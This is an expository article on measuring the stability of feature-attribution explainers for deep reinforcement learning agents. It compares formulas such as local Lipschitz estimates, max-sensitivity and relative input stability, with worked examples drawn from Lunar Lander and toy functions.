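# Stability measures for comparing attribution methods on deep reinforcement learning agents

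## What is being explained and what should stay the same

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The network receives a description of the current situation, picks an action, and then receives a reward or penalty. Training adjusts the network's weights so that it collects more reward over time. Nobody can tell from the weights why the network chose a particular action. Attribution methods try to explain the choice by scoring how much each input contributed to a chosen output, such as the decision to fire an engine. Different methods often disagree about the same decision. Stability measures provide one basis for choosing between them by tracking how much the scores move when somebody changes something that should not matter.

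Most of the difficulty is in deciding which changes should not affect an attribution. This depends on which number the attribution explains and on what exactly has changed.

### A lander with eight inputs

Lunar Lander is a small test task in which an agent, the trained network that acts, must land a spacecraft on a pad. The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation lists eight numbers in the state: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt angle, rotation rate, and two flags for whether each leg touches the ground. The agent has four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. Reward rises as the craft gets closer to the pad, slows down and levels out. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, a safe landing adds 100, a crash subtracts 100, and every frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3.

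The agent's policy $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Its return is the sum of all future rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The state-value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy. The action-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. For example, a craft falling fast just above the ground has a low state-value, but firing the main engine there may have a large positive advantage.

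### How the explainers compute their scores

The explained output, $f(x)$, is the single number that an attribution divides among the inputs. A plain gradient scores input $i$ by the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the current state. This takes little compute, but the derivative depends on the input's units. According to the Farama Foundation's page, Lunar Lander's units are inconsistent (one unit of angular velocity is 0.4 radians per second), so a ranking of the eight raw gradients partly reflects the units. A gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero even though $x$ accounts for the whole rise.

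Integrated Gradients, their own method, adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, so they depend heavily on the baseline $x'$. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is near zero, such as a black image for an image classifier. In Lunar Lander, the all-zeros vector describes an upright, motionless craft at the pad. A competent agent probably values that state highly, which makes the vector a poor neutral baseline for explaining a state-value.

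SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Hide all the features, reveal them one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes when feature $i$ appears. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f_x(C \cup \{i\}) - f_x(C)\big]$$

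Here $F$ is the full set of features and $f_x(C)$ is the expected output given only the features in $C$. Eight features have 256 subsets, which a computer can enumerate, but each additional feature doubles that number, so practical versions use approximations. Kernel SHAP, which *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes as linear LIME combined with Shapley values, assumes that features are independent. It replaces hidden features with values from a background dataset of other states, so it may query the network about impossible states, such as a craft high above the moon with one leg on the ground.

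LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?*, samples inputs near the one being explained, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model is usually linear with few non-zero coefficients, and the coefficients serve as the scores. The sampling is random, so a second run can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

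Occlusion covers part of the input, often with a grey square if the input is an image, and records how much the output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small region instead because, they argue, a grey square adds colour and edges of its own. The altered frame is $I' = I \odot (1-M) + B \odot M$, where $I$ is the game frame, $B$ is a blurred copy, $M$ is a soft circular mask around one location, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The score for that location is half the squared distance between the policy's outputs on $I$ and on $I'$, taken before the final softmax converts them to probabilities. They compute a separate map in the same way for the state-value. The policy map adds up changes over all actions, so it does not explain any one of them. The method also does not work on the lander's eight numbers, which have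 no neighbouring pixels to blur.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, wanted scores for one particular action. They show a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 and traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen has no part in the tactic, but taking it off the board changes the value of every move, so methods that track raw values highlight it. Their method, SARFA, first converts action-values to relative ones with a softmax, $P(s,a) = e^{Q(s,a)} / \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$, and takes the drop $\Delta p$ in the chosen action's share when a feature is perturbed. It then looks at the remaining actions alone and measures how much their shares shifted relative to each other, as a KL divergence $D$ (a standard measure of difference between two probability distributions). With $K = 1/(1+D)$, the score is

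$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

which is low if either $K$ or $\Delta p$ is low. If a perturbation lowers every action-value by 5 points, SARFA's score is 0, while a method that reads the raw action-value reports 5.

### One state, several correct attributions

The queen problem also occurs outside chess. Suppose that drifting away from the pad lowers the lander's return by 20 points whichever action it takes. The lander's position then contributes heavily to the state-value and to each action-value, but contributes nothing to any advantage or to a softmax probability computed from the action-values. All of these attributions are correct. For a given baseline or background, gradients, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values are linear in the function they explain. Since $Q = V + A$, the attribution for an action-value is the attribution for the state-value plus the attribution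 for the advantage. When returns are in the hundreds of points and the actions differ by two or three, an attribution for an action-value may mostly describe the state-value.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network with separate value and advantage streams and drew gradient maps for each on the driving game Enduro. The value map highlighted the road, while the advantage map responded only when a car was immediately in front. Even with separate streams, researchers need to check that each one computes what its name suggests. The version used in all the paper's experiments subtracts the mean advantage over actions, so the "value" stream equals the average action-value over all actions, including ones the policy would never take. This average differs from the state-value, and its attribution can differ too.

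In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) separate three targets of explanation: behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes an action. An outcome is the return the agent gets. A feature contributes to the outcome through the agent's actions, so they compute the return the agent would get if some features were hidden in the state being explained and it had full information in every other state. A prediction is an estimate of the return, and hiding a feature takes information away from the estimator without changing the agent's actions.

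The running example is a car that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction the sign shows right, 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second it shows left, 2 miles, and the car turns left. Each turn subtracts 1 point and arrival adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have led to an equally short route. The Shapley values are as follows.

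| Junction | Target | Direction | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Behaviour (turn right) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Outcome | 0 | 0 |
| First | Prediction | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | Behaviour (turn left) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | Outcome | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | Prediction | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the scores are positive, zero and negative, although the state, policy and formula are the same. With no sign visible, the chance of turning right is 0.5, the average over the two junctions. Seeing either feature raises it to 1, so the two features share the increase of 0.5. The outcome scores are zero because both routes take equally long. The prediction scores are negative because the sign reveals that the return at this junction is below 8.5, the average over the two junctions.

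A Tic-Tac-Toe example from the same paper shows a more serious problem for measuring stability. Against a perfect opponent an optimal agent always draws, so every state has value zero and every square gets a prediction score of zero, even when the agent must block or lose. The outcome attribution puts the most weight on the opponent's two marks, as it should. A stability test on the prediction scores would show no change under any perturbation and would not explain why the agent blocked. Beechey and colleagues note that several earlier papers applied SHAP to a value function this way, which can lead readers to mistake a prediction for an explanation of behaviour.

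The attributions also depend on what "hidden" means. In the road-sign case, if the car follows the direction when it can see it and otherwise guesses, direction gets 0.5 of the credit for turning right and distance gets none, compared with 0.25 each in the table. The definition also matters for the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ when the two inputs are correlated. There, $x_2$ gets no credit if the explainer draws hidden values independently of the visible ones, but if it draws them conditionally on the visible ones, $x_2$ gets credit for the information it carries about $x_1$. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional version because the independent one can produce impossible states, but they leave the choice to the user.

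### Five things a study can vary

Stability is easy to confuse with fidelity and policy robustness. Fidelity is how well an attribution reflects what the output depends on. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), researchers commonly test fidelity by removing the features an explanation marks as critical and checking whether the agent's performance falls. Policy robustness is the agent's ability to keep performing well when conditions change, such as whether it can still land the craft when Lunar Lander's optional wind is turned on. An explainer that returned the same eight scores for every state would be perfectly stable but have little or no fidelity, however well the agent flew.

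Studies of stability change one of five things, and they differ in what one may fairly demand.

1. The input. Nudge the state slightly and recompute the scores. They should stay put if the explained output depends on its inputs in the same way before and after the nudge. If that dependence really changes, because a leg has touched down for example, a faithful attribution has to change with it.
2. The explainer's randomness and settings. New random samples should make no difference beyond sampling error. The same goes for settings that only refine an approximation, such as the number of steps in the Integrated Gradients sum. A new baseline or a new background set changes the quantity under study, and the scores may legitimately move.
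3. The training run. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs on every input get identical attributions, however different their weights. Gradients and Integrated Gradients meet this requirement; DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass scores backwards through the layers, do not. But two training runs will rarely end in exactly the same function, so different scores may be an accurate record of different strategies.
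4. The explainer itself. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, and the Shapley value gives half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective", so disagreement here does not convict either method.
5. The task. Lunar Lander and Pong have no features in common, so nobody can ask for equal scores. What might carry over is the ranking of the explainers.

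On this list, the scores should clearly stay stable only when we draw fresh samples, refine the approximation, or switch to new weights that compute the same function. For the other changes, a large shift in the scores is ambiguous unless someone shows that the agent's dependence on its inputs stayed the same.

### Where image classification misleads

Many of the explainers above come from work on classifiers, where a test set consists of separate images. An agent's states come in sequences, and two frames a moment apart are nearly the same state. Wang and colleagues mention that training on random draws from stored experience helps partly because it reduces this correlation. The correlation also affects evaluation, because a thousand consecutive frames of one landing amount to far fewer than a thousand independent observations. Error bars calculated as if the frames were independent will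 be too narrow, so whole episodes are a safer unit to sample.

The policy also determines which states occur. Beechey and colleagues take their background from the agent's steady-state distribution, roughly the share of time it spends in each state. Two agents could act identically in one state and still receive different Shapley values there because they behave differently elsewhere. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, add that explanations have to keep up with a policy that is still learning, sometimes using data that other policies collected. They train a network to output Shapley values directly, which shares the computation across many states. The explainer's training run can then vary too.

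Averaging signed attributions over states can hide differences between agents. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's average contribution to an action's probability, taken over the agent's own steady-state distribution, is always zero, and that the same holds for predictions. This happens because the scores measure departures from an average, which cancel out. If an agent were retrained ten times, these averages would agree perfectly across the ten agents, whatever each had learned.

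A nudge can also change which action the agent takes. Suppose the lander's action-values are 51.0 for the main engine and 50.9 for doing nothing. A tiny nudge can reverse the order, and an agent that always takes the highest-valued action will switch to doing nothing. Classifiers have similar boundaries, but near-ties may be more common for agents because, as Wang and colleagues observe, the choice of action doesn't affect what happens in many states. Researchers have to decide which action to explain after the nudge. If they keep explaining the main engine, both attributions are for the same action. If they explain the agent's new choice, they compare scores for two different actions and may record the difference as instability.

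## The formulas and what they assume

Measures of input stability quantify how much an explainer's attributions change between a state $x$ and nearby states $x'$. Below, $e(x)$ is the vector of scores that an explainer returns at $x$, one per feature. The formulas differ in how they measure the change and in which nearby states they include. Researchers designed nearly all of them for classifiers, so anyone who applies them to an agent has to make some choices that the formulas don't specify, starting with which output to explain.

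### Absolute change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations. In one of their examples, an image classifier gives a photo of a dog a probability of 0.7308 for "bull mastiff". An alteration that a person can hardly see changes this to 0.7307, yet the gradient map looks very different. They measure the effect with a local Lipschitz estimate:

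$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_2$ is Euclidean length and $B_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The experiments use $\epsilon = 0.1$ and search a box rather than a ball because a box is easier to search. Lower values mean more stable attributions. The paper gives no ideal value and uses the estimate only to compare explainers.

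Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in attribution within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \|e(x')-e(x)\|$$

Max-sensitivity is never more than $r$ times the largest Lipschitz ratio in the same neighbourhood, but it doesn't put an upper limit on that ratio. Most deep networks use ReLU units, which compute $\max(0,z)$, so their gradients can jump. The Lipschitz ratio across a jump has no upper limit because the two states can be arbitrarily close, whereas max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores do.

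Yeh and colleagues define only the maximum. The average version comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*:

$$\mu_A(x) = \int_{z \in \mathcal{N}_r(x)} D\big(e(x), e(z)\big)\, P_x(z)\, dz$$

$D$ is any distance between attributions and $P_x$ is a weighting centred on $x$. The neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_r(x)$ contains the data points within radius $r$ that have the same model output as $x$. A dataset is finite, so in practice the integral is a weighted sum.

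All of these scores depend on the network as well as the explainer, so an explainer can look stable because it was tested on a smooth agent. Yeh and colleagues show that the max-sensitivity of a gradient is at most $r$ times the largest second derivative nearby, since the second derivative measures how fast the gradient changes. For one version of the gradient explainer, they measured 0.21 on a digit classifier trained to resist adversarial inputs and 2.32 on an ordinary classifier. For SHAP, the scores were 0.23 and 0.35.

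Yeh and colleagues write that they scale explanations to length 1 before comparing them, but two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the figure of 2.32 must come from some other scaling. Software libraries also differ. The library attribench normalises attributions before subtracting them, while the "sensitivity" function in BEExAI divides by the length of the noise, which makes it a Lipschitz ratio, so two papers that both report "sensitivity" may have computed different things.

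### Percentage change

Multiply every attribution by 10 and the Lipschitz ratio goes up by 10 as well. This is awkward for comparing explainers, since a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value can differ in size for reasons unrelated to stability. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use percentage changes instead. Their Relative Input Stability (RIS) is

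$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)} \right\|_p}{\max\left( \left\| \dfrac{x-x'}{x} \right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min} \right)}, \qquad x' \in \mathcal{N}_x,\quad \hat y_x = \hat y_{x'}$$

The inner divisions are done feature by feature. The subscript $p$ sets the norm ($p=2$ is Euclidean), and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small positive lower bound that keeps the denominator from reaching zero. $\mathcal{N}_x$ is a set of slightly altered copies of $x$, and $\hat y_x$ is the predicted class at $x$. Despite the name, a higher RIS means a less stable attribution.

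Suppose a state has two features, $x=(1.0, 2.0)$, and changing the first to get $x'=(1.01, 2.0)$ moves the attribution from $e=(0.80, 0.01)$ to $e'=(0.78, 0.03)$. Each score changes by 0.02, so the attribution moves by $\sqrt{0.02^2+0.02^2} \approx 0.028$. Dividing by the input change of 0.01 gives a Lipschitz ratio of about 2.8. RIS uses relative changes instead. The first score changes by 2.5%, the second by 200%, and the input by 1%, so the ratio is about 200. Without the second feature it would be 2.5. Nearly all of the apparent instability under RIS comes from a feature that started with about 1% of the total attribution.

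Multiplying both attributions by 10 raises the Lipschitz ratio to 28 and leaves RIS at 200. An explainer that returned (0.80, 0.01) for every state would score a perfect 0 on both measures. Scaling each attribution to length 1 before subtracting also removes the effect of overall size, but without inflating the small scores, and gives a ratio of about 2.6.

Zeros cause more trouble in Lunar Lander. The floor $\epsilon_{\min}$ applies to the denominator as a whole, so it doesn't prevent division by a single feature that equals zero. Both leg flags are 0 for most of a flight, so the percentage change in a flag is 0/0 if the noise doesn't change it and infinite otherwise. If a program replaces zero with $10^{-6}$, noise of 0.05 on a flag counts as a 50,000-fold change in the input, and almost any explainer will look perfectly stable. An attribution score of zero inflates the numerator instead,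 which makes the explainer look unstable. Even without exact zeros, the result depends on where the craft is. A change of 0.01 in horizontal position is a 2% change at position 0.5 and a 200% change at 0.005. If only that feature changes, the same percentage change in attribution gives an RIS a hundred times lower at 0.005, near the centre of the pad.

### Dividing by the network's own change

Agarwal and colleagues also object that dividing by the change in the input assumes the network behaves the same way at $x$ and $x'$. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points, then slightly moved some of the points. The predicted class stayed the same, but some of the moved points produced activations more like those of the other class. The attributions for those points probably should change. They therefore define two more measures with the same numerator as RIS. Relative Representation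 Stability (RRS) divides by the percentage change in the activations of a hidden layer. Relative Output Stability (ROS) divides by $\|h(x)-h(x')\|_p$, the absolute change in the logits, which are the network's outputs before they are converted to a class or a probability.

Computing RRS requires choosing a layer. Agarwal and colleagues used the first hidden layer of their neural network, taking its output before the ReLU. According to a tutorial for Quantus, an open-source library of explanation metrics, they gave no code examples.

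ROS can make attributions look too stable when an agent outputs action-values. If a nudge lowers all four of the lander's action-values by 20 points, the output vector moves by 40, and ROS divides by that large number. The advantages don't change, so an attribution for an advantage shouldn't change either, but a large change in it could still score as stable. Dividing by the change in the explained output would be safer.

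The same paper claims two inequalities between the measures:

$$\mathrm{RIS} < \lambda_1 L_1 \times \mathrm{RRS}, \qquad \mathrm{RRS} < \lambda_2 L_2 \times \mathrm{ROS}$$

$L_1$ is the most that the hidden activations $h_1$ can change per unit of change in the input, and $L_2$ is the same for the output layer. The other two factors are $\lambda_1 = \|h_1(x)\|_p / \|x\|_p$ and $\lambda_2 = \|h_1(x)\|_p$.

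The first inequality is false as written. Take one input and a hidden layer that multiplies it by 0.1. Any percentage change in the input is then the same percentage change in the hidden layer, so RIS equals RRS. But $L_1$ and $\lambda_1$ are both 0.1, and the inequality puts RIS below 1% of RRS. The proof goes wrong in two places. It treats the length of a feature-by-feature ratio as if it were a ratio of lengths, and in the last line it turns $\lambda_1$ upside down. As long as the floor $\epsilon_{\min}$ plays no part, a correct version is

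$$\mathrm{RIS} \le L_1\, \frac{\max_i |x_i|}{\min_j |h_{1,j}(x)|} \times \mathrm{RRS}$$

This is of little use if even one hidden unit has an activation near zero, which seems likely in a layer of 100 units. The second inequality still holds under the same condition, if read as "at most", because $\|h_1(x)\|_p$ is never smaller than the largest single activation.

Agarwal and colleagues report that the first bound held for all seven explainers they tried on a network trained on census income data, and that it was on average 233% higher than the measured value. This result supports the bound for that network, but it doesn't fix the proof, so the inequality is not a reliable way to infer an agent's RIS from its RRS.

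### An exact explanation that jumps

An explainer can get a high score even when its attributions are correct. For $f(x_1,x_2) = \max(x_1,x_2)$, moving from $(0.500, 0.499)$ to $(0.500, 0.501)$ raises the output by only 0.001. The output depends only on $x_1$ at the first point and only on $x_2$ at the second, so the gradient changes from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. Both gradients are correct, but the attribution has moved by $\sqrt 2$ over a distance of 0.002, which gives a Lipschitz ratio of about 707. Putting the two points closer together would raise the ratio further. RIS is undefined here because one of the original attribution scores is zero.

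Other explainers give very different ratios for the same step. The table uses a baseline of $(0,0)$ for Integrated Gradients and the Shapley values. The smoothed gradient is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, here with a noise standard deviation of 0.1.

| Explainer | At (0.500, 0.499) | At (0.500, 0.501) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 707 |
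| Integrated Gradients | (0.500, 0) | (0, 0.501) | 354 |
| SmoothGrad | (0.503, 0.497) | (0.497, 0.503) | 4.0 |
| Shapley values | (0.2505, 0.2495) | (0.2500, 0.2510) | 0.8 |

The four measure different properties of the function, and none contains an approximation error. Some of these properties change abruptly, which happens often with agents. If an agent always takes the highest-valued action, its state-value estimate is $\max_a Q(s,a)$, and the gradient of that estimate can jump wherever two actions tie.

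Whether this should count against an explainer depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that a person debugging a model may want an exact trace from inputs to outputs, quirks included. They think explanations should be at least as robust as the model, and perhaps more so, for someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind it. It also depends on the size of the input changes that matter. Yeh and colleagues construct a zigzag function whose gradient at $(20, 11.9)$ is zero for the second feature. This is correct for a tiny step, but raising the second feature by 4 raises the output by 2. A smoothed gradient close to $(0.5, 0.5)$ describes the function better at that scale and is also more stable.

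Smoothing lowers the ratio regardless of what the network has learned. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz ratio of SmoothGrad is at most the largest gradient of the function divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For the maximum function with $\sigma=0.1$, this bound is 5, a little above the 4.0 in the table, and doubling $\sigma$ would halve it. Agarwal and colleagues found SmoothGrad the most stable of their seven explainers on RRS and ROS, by 12.7% on average. They set its noise to 0.05, the same value they used for the noise that generated the neighbours, so part of that lead may come from this choice.

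### Similarity functions

Some researchers replace the distance between two attributions with a similarity score, where higher is more stable. These scores usually ignore the size of the nudge, so comparing them is fair only if every explainer gets the same nudges.

Spearman correlation compares rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s ranks in the two attributions, and $n$ is the number of features, then without ties

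$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. It is also commonly used to compare two explainers on one prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study of six explainers on four tasks in which the median correlation was below 0.5. The measure weights all ranks equally, however. Suppose two of the lander's eight inputs have scores of 0.5 and 0.3, and the other six have scores between 0.001 and 0.006. If a nudge reverses the order of those six, the correlation falls to 0.17, even though the two inputs with large scores keep their ranks.

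Top-$k$ overlap compares only the $k$ highest-scoring features from each attribution. If $T_k$ and $T'_k$ are the two sets, the overlap is $|T_k \cap T'_k| / k$. In the example just given, the top-2 overlap is 1. The result can depend heavily on $k$, because when two features on either side of the cut have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can swap them. Chance agreement is also more likely when the state vector is small. Lunar Lander has eight state features, and two random sets of four share half their members on average, so a top-4 overlap of 0.5 is no better than chance.

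Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two attributions:

$$\cos(e,e') = \frac{e \cdot e'}{\|e\|_2\, \|e'\|_2}$$

Cosine similarity does not depend on the scores' overall size, and the largest scores dominate it. In the earlier example, where RIS was about 200, the cosine is 0.9997. For the maximum function, it falls from 1 to 0, which leads to the same conclusion as the Lipschitz ratio.

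Structural similarity, or SSIM, is for attributions that form an image. It compares small windows of the two maps by their means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ee'}$, and averages over all windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_e\mu_{e'}+c_1)(2\sigma_{ee'}+c_2)}{(\mu_e^2+\mu_{e'}^2+c_1)(\sigma_e^2+\sigma_{e'}^2+c_2)}$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. DIDSR's *Source code for evaluator.consistency.SSIM* uses SSIM to score explanations of similar images. Two blank windows score exactly 1, which is a problem for games such as Pong, where most of the screen is empty. If 95% of the windows are blank in both maps and the rest have nothing in common, SSIM can be about 0.95.

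Researchers also have to say whether they compare signed scores or absolute values. Yeh and colleagues compared gradient maps from an image classifier before and after randomising its last layer. The average rank correlation was 0.17 for signed scores and 0.57 for absolute values. For an agent, the sign shows whether a feature counted for or against firing the engine, so taking absolute values can hide a complete reversal.

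### Could the agent ever be in the neighbouring state?

Testing stability with random noise assumes that the network's output is meaningful at any point near a state. In Lunar Lander, noise can change the binary leg-contact values to fractions such as 0.03. In Pong, it covers the frame with speckle that never appears in the game. Training does not prepare the network for such inputs, so a change in attribution there may reveal little about the agent in normal play. This is less of a problem for a robot with noisy sensors, if the test noise resembles the sensor noise.

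Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola offer a version of their estimate that takes neighbours only from an existing sample $X$:

$$\tilde L_X(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in X,\ 0<\|x_i-x_j\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|e(x_i)-e(x_j)\|_2}{\|x_i-x_j\|_2}$$

They used it on categorical criminal-justice records, with about 600 test cases as the sample. For an agent, $X$ could be the states it visited. Bhatt and colleagues also take neighbours from data. The drawback is that a state may have no close neighbours, especially if the input is an image.

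### Is the action the same?

The original RIS includes only neighbours with the same predicted class, as do RRS and ROS. Agarwal and colleagues also include this condition when they describe the Lipschitz estimate, but the formula Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola published doesn't have it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mention only changes subtle enough not to affect the prediction too much. In *XRL-Bench*, a benchmark for explainers of reinforcement learning agents, Xiong, Hu and colleagues give the RIS formula without the condition, so their scores on agents may not cover the same neighbours as RIS scores from elsewhere. By default, Quantus returns "not a number" when the prediction changes.

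For an agent with a few discrete actions, the condition naturally becomes that the highest-valued action stays the same. This removes jumps in the attributions that come from a change of action, though ReLU units can still cause jumps when the action doesn't change. It also removes cases where the top actions have nearly equal values, which may be where someone most wants an explanation, so a study should report how many neighbours it discarded. If the output is continuous, such as the amount of thrust, almost no two states will give exactly the same action, so researchers have to choose a tolerance. Bhatt and colleagues' requirement of equal outputs has the same difficulty when applied to action-values.

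The explained output can change even when the action stays the same. The lander may fire its main engine in both states while the state-value drops by 30 points, and that drop may justify a change in the attribution for the state-value.

### Units and discrete features

Euclidean distance adds up squared differences in position, speed and angle as though they were the same kind of quantity. Expressing one of the lander's speeds in a unit ten times smaller makes its values ten times larger. Noise of the same numerical size then disturbs that speed a tenth as much, so every score can change even though the agent is unchanged. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation over visited states would be a reasonable fix, as long as the study uses the same states for all explainers, and for all agents if it compares agents. RIS avoids units by using percentages, but this causes the problems with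 zero described above.

Discrete features need separate treatment. Agarwal and colleagues write that they replaced each binary feature with a random draw that equals 1 with probability 0.03, to disturb only a few. Taken literally, this would turn nearly every 1 into a 0. For a lander standing on both legs, 94% of the neighbours would have both legs in the air. They probably meant that each binary feature flips with probability 0.03. Even then, a flip changes a feature by 1, while the continuous features change by about 0.05, so any flip accounts for most of the distance between the original state and its neighbour.

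Categories with more than two values are harder still. The benchmark by Xiong and colleagues includes a basketball game where player identity is one of the inputs that the network treats as a category. Adding 0.05 to a player's ID number has no meaning. Neither does a percentage change, since going from player 7 to player 8 would be a 14% change and going from 70 to 71 would be a 1.4% change.

### Does sampling find the maximum?

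These formulas take a maximum over infinitely many states, but a computer tries only some of them. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) describes the usual procedure for max-sensitivity, which is to sample a fixed number of small perturbations and keep the largest change. The result is a lower bound on the true maximum.

How far the estimate falls below the true max-sensitivity depends on which points are sampled. In the earlier example of the maximum function at $(0.5, 0.4)$, if each feature can move by up to 0.06, the gradient stays at $(1,0)$ except in one corner of the box, where $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$. That corner covers 1.4% of the area. The true max-sensitivity is 1.41, but an estimate with no sample in that corner is 0. The chance of sampling the corner at least once is 13% with 10 random samples, 50% with 50, and 94% with 200. Sample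 counts used in practice also range from 10 to 200, and the lowest is the default in Captum, a library of attribution methods.

| Source | Measure | States tried | Size of nudge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Local Lipschitz | 200 (40 for LIME and SHAP) | 0.1 |
| Yeh and colleagues | Max-sensitivity | 50 | 0.1 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | RIS, RRS, ROS | 50 | 0.05 |
| Captum default | Max-sensitivity | 10 | 0.02 |
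| Quantus default | Max-sensitivity | 200 | 0.2 |

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search for the maximum with Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new point based on the results so far. They gave LIME and SHAP a smaller search budget because those methods are slow. A search with a smaller budget tends to find a smaller maximum, which should have made these two methods look more stable. LIME and SHAP still came out less stable than the gradient methods, so the unequal budget can't explain that result.

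Randomness inside the explainer, by contrast, inflates the ratio. If two runs of LIME on the same state differ by 0.01, a neighbour at a distance of 0.001 gets a ratio of about 10 from sampling error alone. A search for the largest ratio tends to favour such close neighbours. Using the same random seed for both states helps, but it doesn't measure how much the scores vary over repeated runs.

An average takes fewer samples to estimate roughly, but it is a poor indicator of rare jumps. In the box above, the average change is only 0.02, even though the attribution can reverse completely.

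### Successive states

One alternative to random noise is to compare each state with the next one in the same episode. Writing $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, the measure is

$$\frac{\|e(s_{t+1})-e(s_t)\|_2}{\|s_{t+1}-s_t\|_2}$$

This is the sample-based estimate with a single neighbour. Both states are guaranteed to be possible, and discrete features change only when they change in the game. The estimate also matches what a person sees when watching an agent with its attributions drawn on top, where flickering scores are hard to follow.

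However, comparing a state with the next one only tests stability in the direction the agent was moving. If a lander descends straight down, the measure barely tests how the explanation responds to changes in horizontal position. The step may also be too large to count as a small perturbation, since both flags and the best action can change at once at touchdown. Researchers can separate such steps from the rest by recording how much the explained output changed and whether the action changed. They also need a rule for pairs of identical states, where the ratio is 0/0.

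Two agents will visit different states, so their scores differ partly because of how they fly. This matters less when comparing explainers on one agent, since they can all use the same recorded episodes.

### Regions where the action stays the same

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, search for neighbours instead of sampling them. Their method works on agents that always choose the same action in a given state, and on states that consist of separate discrete variables. To get the distance between two states $u$ and $v$, they compare the states one variable at a time:

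$$d(u,v) = \sum_{i\,\in\,\mathrm{num}} |u_i - v_i| \;+\; \#\{\, i \in \mathrm{cat} : u_i \neq v_i \,\}$$

The first term sums the differences in the numerical variables, such as coordinates, and the second counts the categorical variables that differ. The search starts at the state of interest, steps to all states at distance 1, keeps those where the agent takes the same action, and continues outwards from them. It finds every state reachable in steps of distance 1 without the action changing, a set called the robustness region. The closest states in which the action differs are also reported.

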